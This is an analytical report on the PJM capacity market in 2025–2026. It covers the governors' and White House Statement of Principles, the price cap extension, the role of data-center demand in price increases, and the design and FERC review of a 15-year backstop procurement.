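The falling share does not show that data centers are becoming less important, because the price cap limited the actual cost in the last three auctions and the collar's floor may have raised the estimated cost without data centers. At $175 per MW-day, the 134,479 MW that PJM bought in December 2025 would have cost $8.6 billion, close to the $9.9 billion in the table.

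The July 2024 auction, for 2025/2026, is a clearer test because it had no price collar. Data centers accounted for most of the cost, but other causes also mattered. Without data centers, the total would still have been $5.4 billion, more than double the previous year's $2.2 billion.

The estimates also assume that nothing else would have changed. Without data centers, lower prices might have led owners to close more plants, which would have pushed prices up again. Because the demand curve is steep, removing any one of several causes could reduce the price sharply, so separate estimates for plant closures, data centers and market rules could add up to more than the whole increase.

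Much of the cost comes from expected demand. Utility Dive reported that about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion for 2027/2028 was for unbuilt data centers that could open by then. Across the first three auctions, such expected growth cost $21.3 billion. If developers cancel projects, customers will have paid higher prices because of demand that never arrived.

### Slow connections and market rules

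Shapiro blamed PJM for being "too damn slow" to connect new plants. He said this had "in part" caused the price increases, according to AP's *White House, governors seek to fix AI-driven power shortages, price spikes* (2026). PJM stopped accepting new connection requests in February 2022 because of its backlog. The National Governors Association, citing the research group RMI, noted that projects that began operating in 2025 had taken more than eight years on average to get connected.

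Mills replied that PJM had reopened the process and that new applicants could expect an agreement within one to two years. Projects with a combined rated output of about 57 GW already had agreements and needed no further studies from PJM.

Both accounts can be right. Years of delay at PJM help explain why so few new plants were ready when prices rose in 2024. By 2026, many projects had PJM's approval but faced other obstacles. Rob Gramlich, president of the consultancy Grid Strategies, told AP that construction permits usually take longer in the region than in Texas. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributed the December shortfall to data centers and "global supply chain friction", an explanation that leaves out PJM's own delays.

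Gramlich also pointed to a choice by states that had opened their electricity markets to competition. Their utilities had not signed long-term contracts with power plants, so technology companies could buy the electricity instead. "States and consumers in the region thought that power was there for them," he said, "but the problem is they hadn't bought it." This helps explain why West Virginia, where many utilities own plants, was less exposed.

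Market rules also added to the cost. In September 2024, the Organization of PJM States, which represents the region's utility regulators, asked PJM to fix flaws in its capacity market. OPSI (2024) quoted the monitor's finding that "flawed market design decisions" and "the exercise of market power" had significantly affected that July's auction, problems the monitor expected to cost consumers billions of dollars. The monitor later attributed most of the same auction's cost to data centers, so the explanations overlap considerably.

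By May 2026, PJM had concluded that its capacity market could not secure enough supply, partly because the market guarantees a price for only one year, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). The one-year guarantee helps explain why high prices led to so few new plants, but not why demand outgrew supply.

The evidence that data centers were the cause is strongest for the December 2025 shortfall. The July 2024 jump in capacity prices had several causes, including power plant closures and market rules. These factors don't fully explain household bills, because fuel and transmission costs also rose. Utility Dive reported that wholesale power in PJM cost $67 billion in 2025, up 54 percent from 2024. Capacity made up less than half of that total. Bowring argues that data centers have also raised energy and transmission costs.

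### What the wording left open

The signers did not need to settle any of this. PJM's *Stakeholder feedback on reliability backstop procurement* (2026) includes a list by Maryland's consumer advocate of the Statement's headings. The headings mention "new generation", "residential customers", "data centers" and "market fundamentals", but not a specific fuel or who caused the problem.

The text is not completely neutral about fuel. According to Hug, the proposed auction would give 15-year commitments to "new baseload generation", a term that favors gas, coal and nuclear plants over wind and solar, though nuclear power was also on Moore's list. The clause on costs is broader and applies to "any new capacity" bought in the auction, as another commenter quoted it to PJM. PJM still had to write the rules on which plants could take part, so each side could hope to influence them.

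The Department of Energy presented the price cap as a temporary limit on payments to existing plants, while Moore's office emphasized protecting residents. The promise to return PJM to "market fundamentals" probably made the cap easier for Republicans to accept.

PJM was a convenient target because both sides could blame it without blaming each other. Shapiro called it a "faceless bureaucratic organization". Wright had criticized Democratic states on 15 January, but the fact sheet for the next day's event blamed PJM and the Biden administration and did not single out any state. Burgum could then speak of a "united front", as Behr reported.

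The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, also welcomed the announcement and said the industry was working to offset costs for other customers. In its *Evergreen Statement on Governors PJM Deal*, the climate group Evergreen Action accused the White House of trying to take credit for the governors' work but also blamed PJM for the crisis.

### Pritzker and Murphy's reservations

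Pritzker and Murphy set out their own view in a separate letter to PJM. The letter appears to date from 16 January. In it they wrote that the governors and the White House had made their announcement "today", and Murphy signed as governor, a term that ended on 20 January. The file is dated 21 January, which is probably when PJM received or published the letter.

The two governors blamed the Trump administration rather than Biden. They were glad that the administration "recognizes this crisis occurring on their watch", and said it had also recognized the merits of the governors' own efforts. They supported the principles but warned that "the details matter".

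Their main condition was that "clean, cheap energy growth will not be sabotaged". They argued that clean power would lower costs, and asked for protection from "federal interference" in building it. This concern was reasonable, since the administration was hostile to wind and solar and the Statement favored baseload plants. The text they had signed would have allowed a backstop auction that excluded renewable energy.

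They also asked that any reform respect "the independence of energy regulators". They did not name an agency, but FERC would have to rule on most of the requests. Its chair, a Trump appointee, had attended the White House event. Kramer reported that the White House had already been using FERC to pressure PJM.

Mills disputed the governors' claim that they had said "time and again" that ordinary customers must not pay for large new users. He said he did not recall receiving a letter saying so. He also said PJM's "connect and manage" plan protected consumers better than the proposal New Jersey had supported in 2025.

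### Electricity bills and elections

Democrats won the 2025 races for governor in New Jersey and Virginia. Electricity prices were a prominent issue in both, according to Kramer. *Speaking with a Manager*, a Policy Gradients article from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that affordable energy was the biggest issue in some states and may have decided the New Jersey race.

New Jersey voters elected another Democrat as governor in 2025, even though electricity bills had jumped that June under a Democratic governor. Virginia voters elected a Democrat to succeed a Republican. These results don't show that voters simply punished the party in charge of their state, and because other issues also influenced both races, they are weak evidence of whom voters blamed for their bills.

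By January 2026, polls showed growing anger about rising costs in general, Colman and Siegel reported, and Republicans had only a narrow majority in Congress to defend. In July, the credit rating agency Morningstar DBRS described growing opposition to data centers across the country and the cancellation of some major projects. It warned that states were considering new taxes, restrictions and temporary bans on data centers, which could make future projects riskier for lenders.

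## The request to extend the cap on capacity prices

The price collar covered only two delivery years, and PJM used it in the auction for the second in December 2025. According to PJM, its regular rules would have allowed a price of about $550 per MW-day from 2028/2029. The signers wanted PJM to keep the collar for the 2028/2029 and 2029/2030 auctions. PJM's board agreed within a month, and FERC approved the extension on 28 April 2026.

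### Shapiro's complaint and the settlement

Shapiro and Pennsylvania filed their complaint against PJM on 30 December 2024. They argued that the maximum auction price was too high because PJM's connection backlog and late auctions kept new plants from responding to it. According to FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions and Dismissing Complaint* (2025), they claimed that customers could therefore pay up to $20.4 billion extra over two years without getting any more capacity. The governors of Delaware, Illinois, Maryland and New Jersey supported them. Moore also wrote to PJM's board in January 2025, the Maryland Energy Administration noted.

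The dispute was over the formula for PJM's maximum capacity price. PJM estimates what a standard new plant must earn to cover its costs, then subtracts what the plant would make from selling energy and other services. The result is the net cost of new entry, the amount the plant needs from the capacity market. PJM's maximum price was the higher of the full cost and 1.75 times the net cost. Shapiro wanted 1.5 times the net cost, which would have been $321 at the $214 estimate that FERC later used.

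In January 2025, Shapiro and PJM settled on a cap of about $325, almost exactly what he had asked for, but PJM also wanted a floor of about $175. The maximum for the next auction had been about $500 and the minimum zero, so the settlement lowered the maximum and raised the minimum by about $175 each. PJM argued that because the cap limited what investors could earn, they also needed protection from very low prices.

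The market monitor saw no economic basis for a floor. It pointed out that $175 was well above the $116.30 average for all auctions before 2025/2026. New Jersey's utility commission would also have preferred no floor, but called it "an acceptable price to pay" for the cap.

FERC approved the collar 4–0 in April 2025, Utility Dive reported. When opponents of the floor asked FERC to reconsider, PJM replied that FERC had previously accepted a temporary floor in New England (PJM 2025). PJM first used the collar in July 2025 (PJM 2025), and the price reached the cap in both of that year's auctions.

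### How the cap and floor change the demand curve

For 2026/2027, PJM started with its usual demand curve, which was flat at the maximum price up to 99 percent of the reliability requirement, then sloped down to zero at 104.5 percent. PJM replaced the top of the curve with a horizontal line at the cap and the bottom with a horizontal line at the floor, leaving the part between them unchanged. The floor line extended to the right without limit, so PJM would accept every offer below $175 however much capacity it had already bought.

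Based on the approximate figures in FERC's order, the price would start to fall from the cap once PJM had about 100.3 percent of its capacity requirement, and would reach the floor at about 101.4 percent. The price could therefore be at the cap even when PJM had slightly more capacity than it needed, as the market monitor complained. East Kentucky Power Cooperative, a utility owned by its customers, objected that the price could not rise above the cap when PJM had too little capacity.

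In a severe shortage, the offers run out before they reach the demand curve. PJM then draws a vertical line up from the last megawatt offered and sets the price where that line meets the curve, as explained in Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026). If the line meets the flat part of the curve, the price is the maximum that PJM's rules allow, even if no plant asked for that much.

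The cap changes slightly from year to year because PJM divides a fixed $256.75 per megawatt of rated output by the credit it gives a standard gas turbine. Credits of 78, 77 and 79 percent produced caps of $329.17, $333.44 and $325 in the first three auctions. The 2.5 percent price cut that PJM announced in July 2026 therefore came from a higher credit for the turbine.

### From the Statement to FERC's approval

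PJM's board asked members in January whether they supported an extension. The answers, published by PJM (2026) in February, showed that power plant owners disagreed among themselves:

- Talen Energy supported the collar while PJM prepared its backstop procurement, which Talen considered the only way to get new plants built.
- Alpha Generation would accept a cap of $420 as part of a larger package of reforms.
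- The owners of three plants that run mainly at times of peak demand opposed any extension, which they said would delay construction.

Exelon, which owns utilities in Chicago, Philadelphia and Baltimore, wanted the collar extended for at least two auctions and expected the extension to save customers tens of billions of dollars. Many households sent almost identical answers that supported a cap of $325 or less and opposed any floor. If PJM would not extend the cap, they wanted it to postpone the next auction.

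PJM's board decided on 12 February to seek the extension. Its *Board Decision on Price Collar for 2028/2029 and 2029/2030 Capacity Auctions* (2026) cites the feedback, the planned backstop procurement and a review of whether PJM's markets gave investors enough reason to build. It also acknowledges the Statement of Principles, though six governors had already asked for an extension in December.

PJM filed the proposal on 27 February. It argued that the collar would keep prices stable until it completed the backstop procurement and the review, according to the law firm newsletter Troutman Energy Report. Some opponents wanted a lower cap and others a higher one. Duquesne Light, a Pittsburgh utility, proposed a cap of $175 and a floor of $94, while the power plant owner Vistra favored a cap of about $420. The market monitor supported the cap but still opposed the floor.

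PJM (2026) replied on 6 April that FERC only had to decide whether PJM's proposal was just and reasonable, not choose the best number. It also warned that rejecting the filing would probably delay the next auction.

FERC accepted the extension as a temporary measure. It found that conditions in PJM still justified a collar to address "concerns about excessive price volatility" (quoted by the American Public Power Association). In *FERC extends PJM electricity price cap into 2030*, Camacho (2026) called the ruling a win for the White House and the governors led by Shapiro.

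FERC Commissioner David Rosner voted for the extension, and in his concurrence he cited the Statement as evidence that the states shared PJM's plans. But he warned that extending the collar without changing PJM's market rules and the states' permitting and procurement rules would "only make the situation in PJM more challenging".

### The July 2026 auction

On 14 July, PJM announced the results of the first auction under the extension. The price was $325 throughout the region, and the total value was $16.4 billion, the same as in December. PJM secured 149,182 MW, including capacity from utilities that supply themselves, which was 6,831 MW short of the required 156,013 MW.

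PJM had secured about 3,400 MW more than in December, but the shortfall still grew slightly. Much of the increase came from changes in how PJM counted capacity. According to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), gas capacity rose by 5,639 MW, partly because PJM gave gas plants more credit. Some coal units had also switched to gas, and some plants that had sat out the previous auction took part. Coal capacity fell by 2,941 MW.

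Higher credits also raise the requirement. The average credit rose from 77.2 to about 78.3 percent, which accounts for roughly 2,300 MW of the 3,613 MW increase in the requirement. Higher forecast demand, mainly from large loads, accounts for the rest. New plants and upgrades supplied only 525 MW, down from 774 MW in December.

Owners of existing plants earned much more than developers of new ones. Utility Dive reported that Constellation Energy sold 18,875 MW of capacity, worth about $2.2 billion for the year. Vistra expected $1.3 billion and Talen expected $1.2 billion.

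The auction for 2029/2030 will be the last under the extended collar. In July, PJM still planned to hold it in December 2026, and the American Public Power Association had earlier said it would close on 15 December.

### How much the cap has saved

In January, the Pennsylvania Governor's Office claimed that Shapiro's complaint had already saved consumers $18.2 billion. It expected two more years of the cap to save about $27 billion. PJM has published its own estimates, which it made by rerunning each auction without the collar, using plant owners' actual offers. The table compares those estimates with the governor's claims, splitting the $27 billion equally between the two years.

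| Delivery year | Actual price | Simulated price without the collar | Saving estimated by PJM | Saving claimed by Shapiro | Extra capacity without the collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026/2027 | $329.17 | $388.57 | $2.9 billion | $8.3 billion | None |
| 2027/2028 | $333.44 | $529.80 ($542.83 in the Dominion zone) | $9.9 billion | $9.9 billion | About 800 MW |
| 2028/2029 | $325.00 | $554.72 ($776.69 in northern Illinois) | $13.3 billion | $13.5 billion | 77 MW |

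Shapiro's claim that the cap saved $8.3 billion in the first auction looks far too high. PJM bought 134,205 MW, so each extra dollar on the daily price per MW adds about $49 million a year (134,205 × 365). A saving of $8.3 billion implies that the price would have been $169 higher without the cap, at about $499. Shapiro's office probably assumed that the price would have reached the old maximum of about $500, but in PJM's simulation it rose only to $388.57. For the second auction, the governor's figure matches PJM's estimate. By PJM's figures, the cap saved $12.8 billion across the two auctions, about 30 percent less than he claimed.

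The forecast of $27 billion has been more accurate so far. It equals $13.5 billion a year, which means that if PJM bought about 135,000 MW, as in the previous auctions, the price without the cap would have to be $274 higher, or about $599. With the 138,318 MW PJM actually bought in July, the difference is $267 and the implied price is $592. PJM's simulation gives an average of about $588, including the higher price in northern Illinois, which alone accounts for about $1.7 billion of the estimated saving. The other half of the $27 billion depends on the auction for 2029/2030.

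All of these figures measure savings against what PJM's other rules would have allowed. In the last two auctions, PJM was so short of capacity that the simulated price was probably at or near the top of the regular demand curve, which would make the saving roughly the difference between two maximum prices set by rules. Measured against the $420 cap that Vistra and Alpha Generation preferred, the July 2026 saving would have been only about $4.8 billion.

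PJM also acknowledges that it doesn't know how owners would have changed their offers without the collar. Higher prices might have persuaded some to keep old plants open. But in December 2025, PJM would have needed roughly 5,000 MW more before the price began to fall from the regular maximum. Owners were unlikely to find that much in the 18 months before delivery. The savings figure also counts capacity that LSEs own or have under contract, so customers' actual savings are smaller.

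### Does the cap discourage new plants?

Critics of the cap argue that it weakens the incentive to build new plants just when PJM needs them most. East Kentucky Power Cooperative told FERC in 2025 that plants might close or sell their capacity to neighboring regions, where price caps were more than $160 higher. PJM acknowledged in its report on the July 2026 auction that a cap below the regular demand curve can reduce investment and therefore supply.

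Estimates differ on whether $325 is enough to pay for a new plant. In 2025, FERC defended the cap as 52 percent above the net cost of new entry, then estimated at $214. By the time PJM asked for the extension, its estimate had risen to $289, leaving the cap only 12 percent higher. The power company LS Power had already cited a preliminary figure of $513 for a gas turbine starting up in 2028. Julia Hoos of Aurora Energy Research, a consultancy, told Utility Dive that new plants needed "significantly more" than $325.

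Investors also care how long a price will last. East Kentucky Power Cooperative cited an estimate of $870 for a turbine that receives payments for only five years. PJM called that figure irrelevant because it assumes the owner must recover the plant's costs in that time. But an investor who expects politicians to intervene whenever prices rise may make a similar assumption.

FERC rejected this concern in 2025, partly because the collar was temporary and its floor gave plant owners some security. A year later, FERC extended the collar. Hoos said PJM was "well on our way to facing an intervention doom loop", in which one intervention leads to another.

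Supporters of the cap reply that a higher price would have bought very little extra capacity. In July 2026, PJM accepted 99 percent of the capacity offered, and in its simulation without the collar, the auction secured only 77 MW more. Exelon argued that few new plants could open before 2030 at any price, so customers would pay existing plants more and get almost nothing in return. Even the Electric Power Supply Association, which represents independent power producers, said after the auction that its members had proposed tens of gigawatts of projects but faced barriers to building them. It listed permits and grid connections among the areas that needed improvement.

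The December 2025 auction provides less support for the cap. Without the cap, PJM could have bought about 800 MW more capacity, or about 12 percent of that auction's shortfall. PJM admitted to FERC that owners might sell some of this rejected capacity to neighboring regions, but considered stable prices more important.

The supporters are probably right about the short term. With less than two years between each auction and delivery, a higher price could keep some plants open but could not produce enough new ones to end the shortage. The simulations cannot show the cap's longer-term effect, because they use only the offers that owners made under the cap and so leave out any project a company abandoned because of it. In arguing against Duquesne's lower cap, PJM told FERC that developers decide whether to build based on the prices they expect over many years. That point also supports the critics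 of the $325 cap.

A uniform cap also hides where PJM needs capacity most. Senator Yaw and several conservative groups argued that the cap made other states subsidize Virginia, Maryland and New Jersey. PJM replied that transmission limits cause prices to differ between areas, and that prices could still differ below the cap. The simulations do not support the senator's choice of states. Without the cap, the Dominion zone would have paid only $13 more than the rest of PJM in December 2025, and northern Illinois would have paid $222 more in July 2026. Under the cap, companies had no extra incentive to build in northern Illinois, where the simulated shortage was worst.

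### Why the cap has not lowered bills

The capped price of $325 is still more than eleven times the 2024/2025 price in most of PJM. The household with 3 kW of peak demand will pay about $356 for capacity in 2028/2029, only about $9 less than the year before. Under PJM's regular rules, it would pay about $607 at the simulated price of $554.72, so the cap saves it about $251.

The cap caused only part of the decreases that some customers saw. The capacity price in the Baltimore zone fell from $466.35 to $329.17 in the July 2025 auction. In PJM's simulation without the collar, it fell to $388.57, so the cap accounts for less than half of the drop.

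If supply recovers before the collar ends, the floor will limit how much customers benefit. At the $175 floor, the household would still pay about $192 a year, six times what it paid in 2024/2025. The cap also does not limit the cost of energy, transmission or local wires.

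## The request for an emergency auction with 15-year contracts

To bring in new plants, the signers wanted PJM to hold a separate auction by September 2026 and guarantee the winners a price for 15 years. The price cap limited what customers paid but did little to attract new plants. PJM's board approved a version of the auction plan in July. FERC accepted it on 29 September but suspended it for five months, and PJM now hopes to open the bidding on 1 March 2027.

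### The rule PJM already had

According to Latham & Watkins, PJM's existing tariff allowed it to ask FERC to approve a backstop procurement after three consecutive auctions had fallen short. Only one auction had fallen short when the governors signed. A second fell short in July 2026, and PJM had scheduled the next for December, so it could not have used this rule before the end of the year.

The signers wanted PJM to act after the first shortfall and to buy only new capacity. Before the Statement, FERC had ordered PJM to report by 19 January on changes to the backstop rules, according to Certrec's *FERC Directs Nation’s Largest Grid Operator to Create New Rules*.

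The signers saw no need for further consultation, but PJM's board thought the existing rules lacked the necessary detail, and PJM's members discussed the design until the end of June.

### Why a lender cares about 15 years

Developers usually borrow much of the cost of a power plant and repay it over many years. Suppose a gas turbine costs $2 million per megawatt, the figure implied by the White House's January estimate. PJM credits such a turbine with 79 percent of its rated output. At the capped price of $325 per megawatt-day, each megawatt of the plant would earn about $94,000 a year from the capacity market.

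The base auction guarantees one year of that income, which covers less than 5 percent of the construction cost. The lender has to guess the price for every later year, and prices in recent auctions have ranged from about $29 to $333.

At the 9.5 percent discount rate that PJM uses to compare bids, 15 years of guaranteed capacity payments at $325 are worth about $734,000 per megawatt today, or 37 percent of the construction cost. At $555, the average ceiling PJM later chose, they are worth $1.25 million, or 63 percent. The owner still has to earn the rest by selling energy, but the lender can rely on the capacity payments as long as the plant works.

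PJM considered guaranteeing energy revenue as well. It acknowledged in the June version of its *Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) that this might give investors more certainty, but worried that a guarantee would complicate PJM's other markets and weaken the incentive for plants to perform well.

The idea that investors need longer guarantees has support outside the industry. In *Principles to Guide PJM Market Reforms* (2026), the environmental group Sierra Club agrees with PJM that one-year commitments may not suit the financing of new supply, but complains that PJM's analysis largely leaves out other barriers.

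### Who bids, who buys and who signs

The bidders in the auction would be companies that want to build power plants. Technology companies would have no part in the auction itself, although people often describe them as bidding for electricity. According to Latham & Watkins' summary of the Statement, PJM would run the auction, the winning plants would get the price guarantee, and load-serving entities (LSEs) would pay.

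Technology companies would pay indirectly, if states and utilities passed the cost on to them. Bloomberg Law therefore described the plan more accurately when it said it would make these companies "effectively fund" new plants. Burgum went further in the Department of Energy's release, promising "new power plants funded by the technology companies, not taxpayers".

PJM's design has the same structure. Developers offer capacity, PJM selects the winners, and load-serving entities pay through PJM's regular billing. Winning developers take on a commitment under PJM's tariff, and data center companies sign no agreement. In an earlier version, PJM's settlement company would have been the developers' counterparty, acting on behalf of the utilities that own local power lines.

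Technology companies can sign contracts through a separate program that PJM calls bilateral matchmaking. PJM and the consultancy Charles River Associates confidentially introduce power plant developers to data center companies and other buyers. The two sides then negotiate terms without PJM and are not required to sign a contract. Buyers can share a plant or combine several plants to meet their needs.

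### How the plan changed between April and July

In January, PJM wrote that the Statement would "inform" the new rules, Utility Dive reported. In February, PJM was still trying to meet the September target, according to RTO Insider (2026). But under the April version of PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), the matchmaking would run from September 2026 to March 2027, and PJM would begin its own purchase only afterwards. PJM thought companies would share risks more efficiently if they negotiated directly, and it had been advised that they needed about six months.

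The April plan met the September deadline only if the matchmaking counted as the start of the auction. A 20 April post on Energy Central described PJM as "still grasping at straws". Later that month, FERC Commissioner Rosner warned against extending the price collar without wider reforms.

The board changed course in May. Its chair, Paula Conboy, said that waiting until 2027 presented "a heightened reliability risk" (Acharya, 2026, *PJM moves up ‘backstop’ reliability auction to September*). PJM decided to run its own purchase alongside the matchmaking. It had received about 450 responses to a request for information, and most of the developers and buyers who replied were ready to start negotiating directly.

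On 27 July, the board chose a design close to its staff's proposal. It rejected a plan for voluntary subscriptions because buyers might not commit to enough capacity to cover the shortfall (PJM, 2026). According to *PJM's Proposal to FERC Targets Data Centers and Other Large Load Customers* (Kasznica, Cooper and Landau, 2026), the board expected large loads to add about 70 GW of demand by 2038, and about 15 GW of generation had closed since 2022.

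PJM filed the plan with FERC on 31 July, in docket ER26-3380. The American Public Power Association reported that PJM described the plan as consistent with the goals of the governors and the White House. The table compares the April and July plans with the amended October plan, which PJM outlined in *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026).

| | April plan | July plan | October plan |
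|---|---|---|---|
| Bidding in PJM's purchase | From March 2027 | 30 September to 21 October 2026 | 1 to 28 March 2027 |
| Results | No date | By 2 December 2026 | 10 May 2027 |
| Initial target | About 15 GW | 6,831 MW | About 6,800 MW, to be recalculated |
| Length of guarantee | 2 to 15 years | Up to 15 years | Up to 15 years |
| Latest opening date | June 2031 | June 2032 | No change announced |
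| Price limit | Undecided | Average of $555 | Average of $555 |

The target fell by more than half between April and July because PJM changed what it was meant to cover. The April target of 15 GW was the growth in large loads that PJM forecast from 2026 to 2029. The July target of 6,831 MW is the shortfall in the July 2026 base auction.

### How the July design works

PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* sets out the July design. It starts from the 6,831 MW and subtracts new supply that companies have already arranged, including new plants under signed contracts, new plants in state-approved utility plans, and demand cuts that data centers have committed to.

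New power plants and batteries can compete, as can reopened plants and expansions of existing ones. Companies can also offer demand cuts or small local generators if these are new to the capacity market. In its June paper, PJM excluded existing plants whose owners merely postpone retirement, renew a license or switch fuel. It also excluded plants that had already sold capacity for 2028/2029, because counting them again would not reduce the shortfall.

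Every project must start operating by 1 June 2032. Developers of plants and batteries have to show a construction schedule, control of the site, plans for financing and permits, and evidence that they have arranged to buy major equipment such as turbines. They also need experience with similar projects or a contractor who has it. PJM also wants evidence of a pipeline connection for gas plants.

PJM then ranks the projects by the first delivery year they offer, and by cost within each year. In an example in the June paper, PJM picks a more expensive project over a cheaper one because the more expensive project opens earlier and is enough to meet the target. PJM later found that an example in its FERC filing did not accurately show how it would choose the cheapest offers for each delivery year, and it sent a fuller example on 14 August (PJM, 2026).

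The guarantee covers a fixed period, from June 2028 to May 2043, so a plant that opens in June 2032 would get 11 years rather than 15. At $555, those 11 years would be worth about 53 percent of the construction cost of the turbine in the earlier example, measured from the day it opened.

#### The price ceiling

Each winner receives the price it bid, unlike in the base auction, where everyone receives the same price. In June, PJM wanted to reject every bid above $555 per MW-day. The board applied the limit to the average price instead, so a few more expensive projects can still win. PJM could, for instance, buy 3,000 MW at $500 and 1,000 MW at $720, since the average is $555.

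The $555 figure is the top of the regular 2028/2029 demand curve before the price collar is applied. PJM is therefore willing to pay new plants, on average, about as much as the July base auction would have paid all plants without the cap.

PJM does not plan to test bids for market power. It argues that one high bid cannot raise the price for everyone when each winner receives the price it bid, and that it could not force a developer to take part. But PJM expects developers to bid what they think the market will bear rather than their costs. Developers know the ceiling, and if few projects qualify, the average could be close to $555.

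#### How payment works

Backstop plants must also take part in the base auction, where they have to offer their capacity at $0. They keep what they earn there, and a separate payment raises or lowers the total to the price they bid. This arrangement is called a contract for differences. PJM gives the example of a plant that bids $400 for 100 MW:

- If the base auction price is $300, the plant earns $30,000 a day there, and LSEs pay it another $10,000.
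- If the price is $500, the plant earns $50,000 a day and pays back $10,000.

The plant receives $40,000 a day either way, but only for the capacity it delivers, so the owner loses money if PJM later lowers the credit for that type of plant.

If a plant opens late, its developer owes 20 percent of the plant's daily price for each day of delay, unless the only cause is unfinished work on the grid. After three years of delay, the plant loses the guarantee. Developers must post three years of these charges as collateral when they bid. For 100 MW at $555 per MW-day, the collateral is $12.2 million, about 5 percent of the cost of building the turbine in the earlier example. A developer whose costs rise sharply might choose to forfeit the collateral and abandon the project.

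### What the purchase would cost

If PJM bought all 6,831 MW at the average ceiling of $555 per MW per day, the plants would receive about $1.38 billion a year, or $20.8 billion over 15 years. The total would be lower if some of the plants opened after June 2028.

Part of that money would come from the base auction. The table shows how the $1.38 billion would divide at different base auction prices.

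| Base auction price ($/MW-day) | Plants earn in the base auction | LSEs pay on top |
|---|---|---|
| $175 (current floor) | $0.44 billion | $0.95 billion |
| $325 (current cap) | $0.81 billion | $0.57 billion |
| $555 | $1.38 billion | Nothing |
| $650 | $1.62 billion | The plants pay back $0.24 billion |

PJM bought 138 GW of capacity in its July base auction, according to *Facing economic, capacity and regulatory pressures, PJM offers new policies* (Jaffe, 2026). The backstop plants would add about 5 percent to that, at a price up to 71 percent higher per megawatt.

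Developers would need gas turbines with a rated output of about 8,650 MW to supply 6,831 MW of credited capacity. At $2,000 per kilowatt, these would cost $17 billion to build, close to the administration's $15 billion. But *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think the target could fall to 630 MW because utilities have lowered their forecasts. By the same calculation, the new plants would then cost $1.6 billion to build, and payments would be at most about $128 million a year.

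### FERC's order and the return to March 2027

FERC ruled on 29 September, the day before PJM planned to open the bidding. Duwve explained on the Troutman Energy Report blog that FERC accepted the proposal but suspended it for five months and ordered a paper hearing, in which the parties argue in writing. The hearing covered how to divide the costs, what a transmission owner must pay if it leaves PJM, and how much collateral LSEs must post.

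FERC also opened a case under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act in case the hearing led to changes, but it encouraged PJM to avoid the hearing by filing a new proposal that addressed these concerns. FERC's chair, Laura Swett, who had praised the governors' agreement in January, called the situation a "mess" (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*).

PJM described its plan as "largely accepted", while Howland called the approval partial. Both descriptions are fair because FERC did not order a hearing on the ceiling, the 15-year term or the ranking of projects, but PJM could not start buying.

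Under the July plan, LSEs would have had to post $1.5 million in collateral for every megawatt assigned to them, or $10.2 billion for the full target. That is more than seven years of payments at the ceiling. A transmission owner leaving PJM would have had to pay its area's remaining share in advance. For an area with a tenth of the target, this could have been about $2.1 billion at the start of the term. That would have been a considerable obstacle for a state that wanted its utilities to leave, as Shapiro had threatened.

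PJM filed an amended plan on 29 October. The new plan lowered the collateral, changed how PJM would divide the costs, and made LSEs that leave PJM responsible for their charges until the term ends. It also made bidding slightly easier by giving bidders more time to correct mistakes and by not requiring developers whose projects PJM is already studying to prove again that they control the site.

FERC normally has 60 days to act on such a filing, so a ruling would be due by about 28 December. If FERC approves the amended plan, the purchase will begin six months after the signers' deadline. In April, PJM had proposed the same start month, but it then abandoned that date as too risky.

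The old backstop rule could become relevant before then, because a shortfall in the December base auction would be the third in a row. But *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that on 19 November, state consumer advocates and the market monitor urged PJM to postpone that auction until it removes data centers from the demand forecast. They argued that going ahead would threaten reliability and could cost consumers billions.

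### Can developers build in time?

The purchase is meant to cover a shortfall that begins in June 2028, less than 13 months after PJM would announce the winners. Large gas plants take years to build, and manufacturers have long waiting lists for turbines. Batteries, expansions of existing plants and agreements to cut demand could be ready sooner, but filling a gap of 6,831 MW would require large quantities of them.

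CBRE, a property consultancy, doubted that even the April plan's deadline of June 2031 left enough time. It expected only a few gas and battery projects to open by then, and thought data center companies would sign contracts with those during the matchmaking, leaving PJM little to buy except demand cuts and small local generators.

PJM has since moved the deadline to June 2032 and given priority to projects that open early. The extra year helps, though the postponement has used up about five months of it. PJM says only that the purchase would "begin to address" the growth in demand. It has forecast a shortfall of 50 to 60 GW within the next decade, seven to nine times the July target.

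The signers had asked PJM to give the winners priority in its connection studies, but PJM decided against a special track, so winning a guarantee would not get a project connected to the grid any faster. Developers must include the estimated cost of grid upgrades in their bids and pay the difference if their estimate is too low. This protects customers from that risk, but it could discourage developers whose studies have barely begun, or lead them to bid higher.

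The purchase is therefore unlikely to reduce the 2028/2029 shortage much. It could help more in the early 2030s, when most of the larger plants would open.

### Would companies build the plants anyway?

A price guarantee increases supply only if it leads to projects that would not otherwise go ahead. PJM's entry requirements make this harder. A developer who already has a site, a financing plan and a turbine on order is more likely to finish on time, but also more likely to build without the guarantee. A less advanced project needs the guarantee more, but PJM has good reason to doubt that such a project would open by 2032.

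Recent auctions suggest that developers need more than the one-year price. New plants supplied very little in the July auction, although PJM had approved about 57 GW of projects for connection. Talen saw the backstop as the only way to get plants built. But some of the approved projects lack permits or equipment, which a guaranteed price cannot directly provide.

PJM took some steps to avoid paying for capacity it would have had anyway. Besides excluding plants with existing commitments, it lets a new project take over an old plant's grid connection rights only if the old plant has closed or its owner had announced the closure by 10 April 2026. The cutoff was probably meant to stop owners from closing a working plant to win a 15-year guarantee for its replacement.

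CBRE predicts that data centers will sign contracts with the best projects. This is not necessarily a problem for the plan, because PJM would subtract those contracts from its target and the buyers themselves would pay for the plants. However, PJM would then choose from projects that no company had wanted, possibly at prices near the ceiling.

### The administration's preference for coal, gas and nuclear

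PJM's rules do not favor a particular fuel, although the administration wanted baseload plants. The clean energy projects that Pritzker and Murphy worried about can compete, as can batteries. But PJM buys credited capacity and gives wind and solar less credit than plants that can run on demand, so a solar farm would have to be much larger than a gas plant to earn the same payment.

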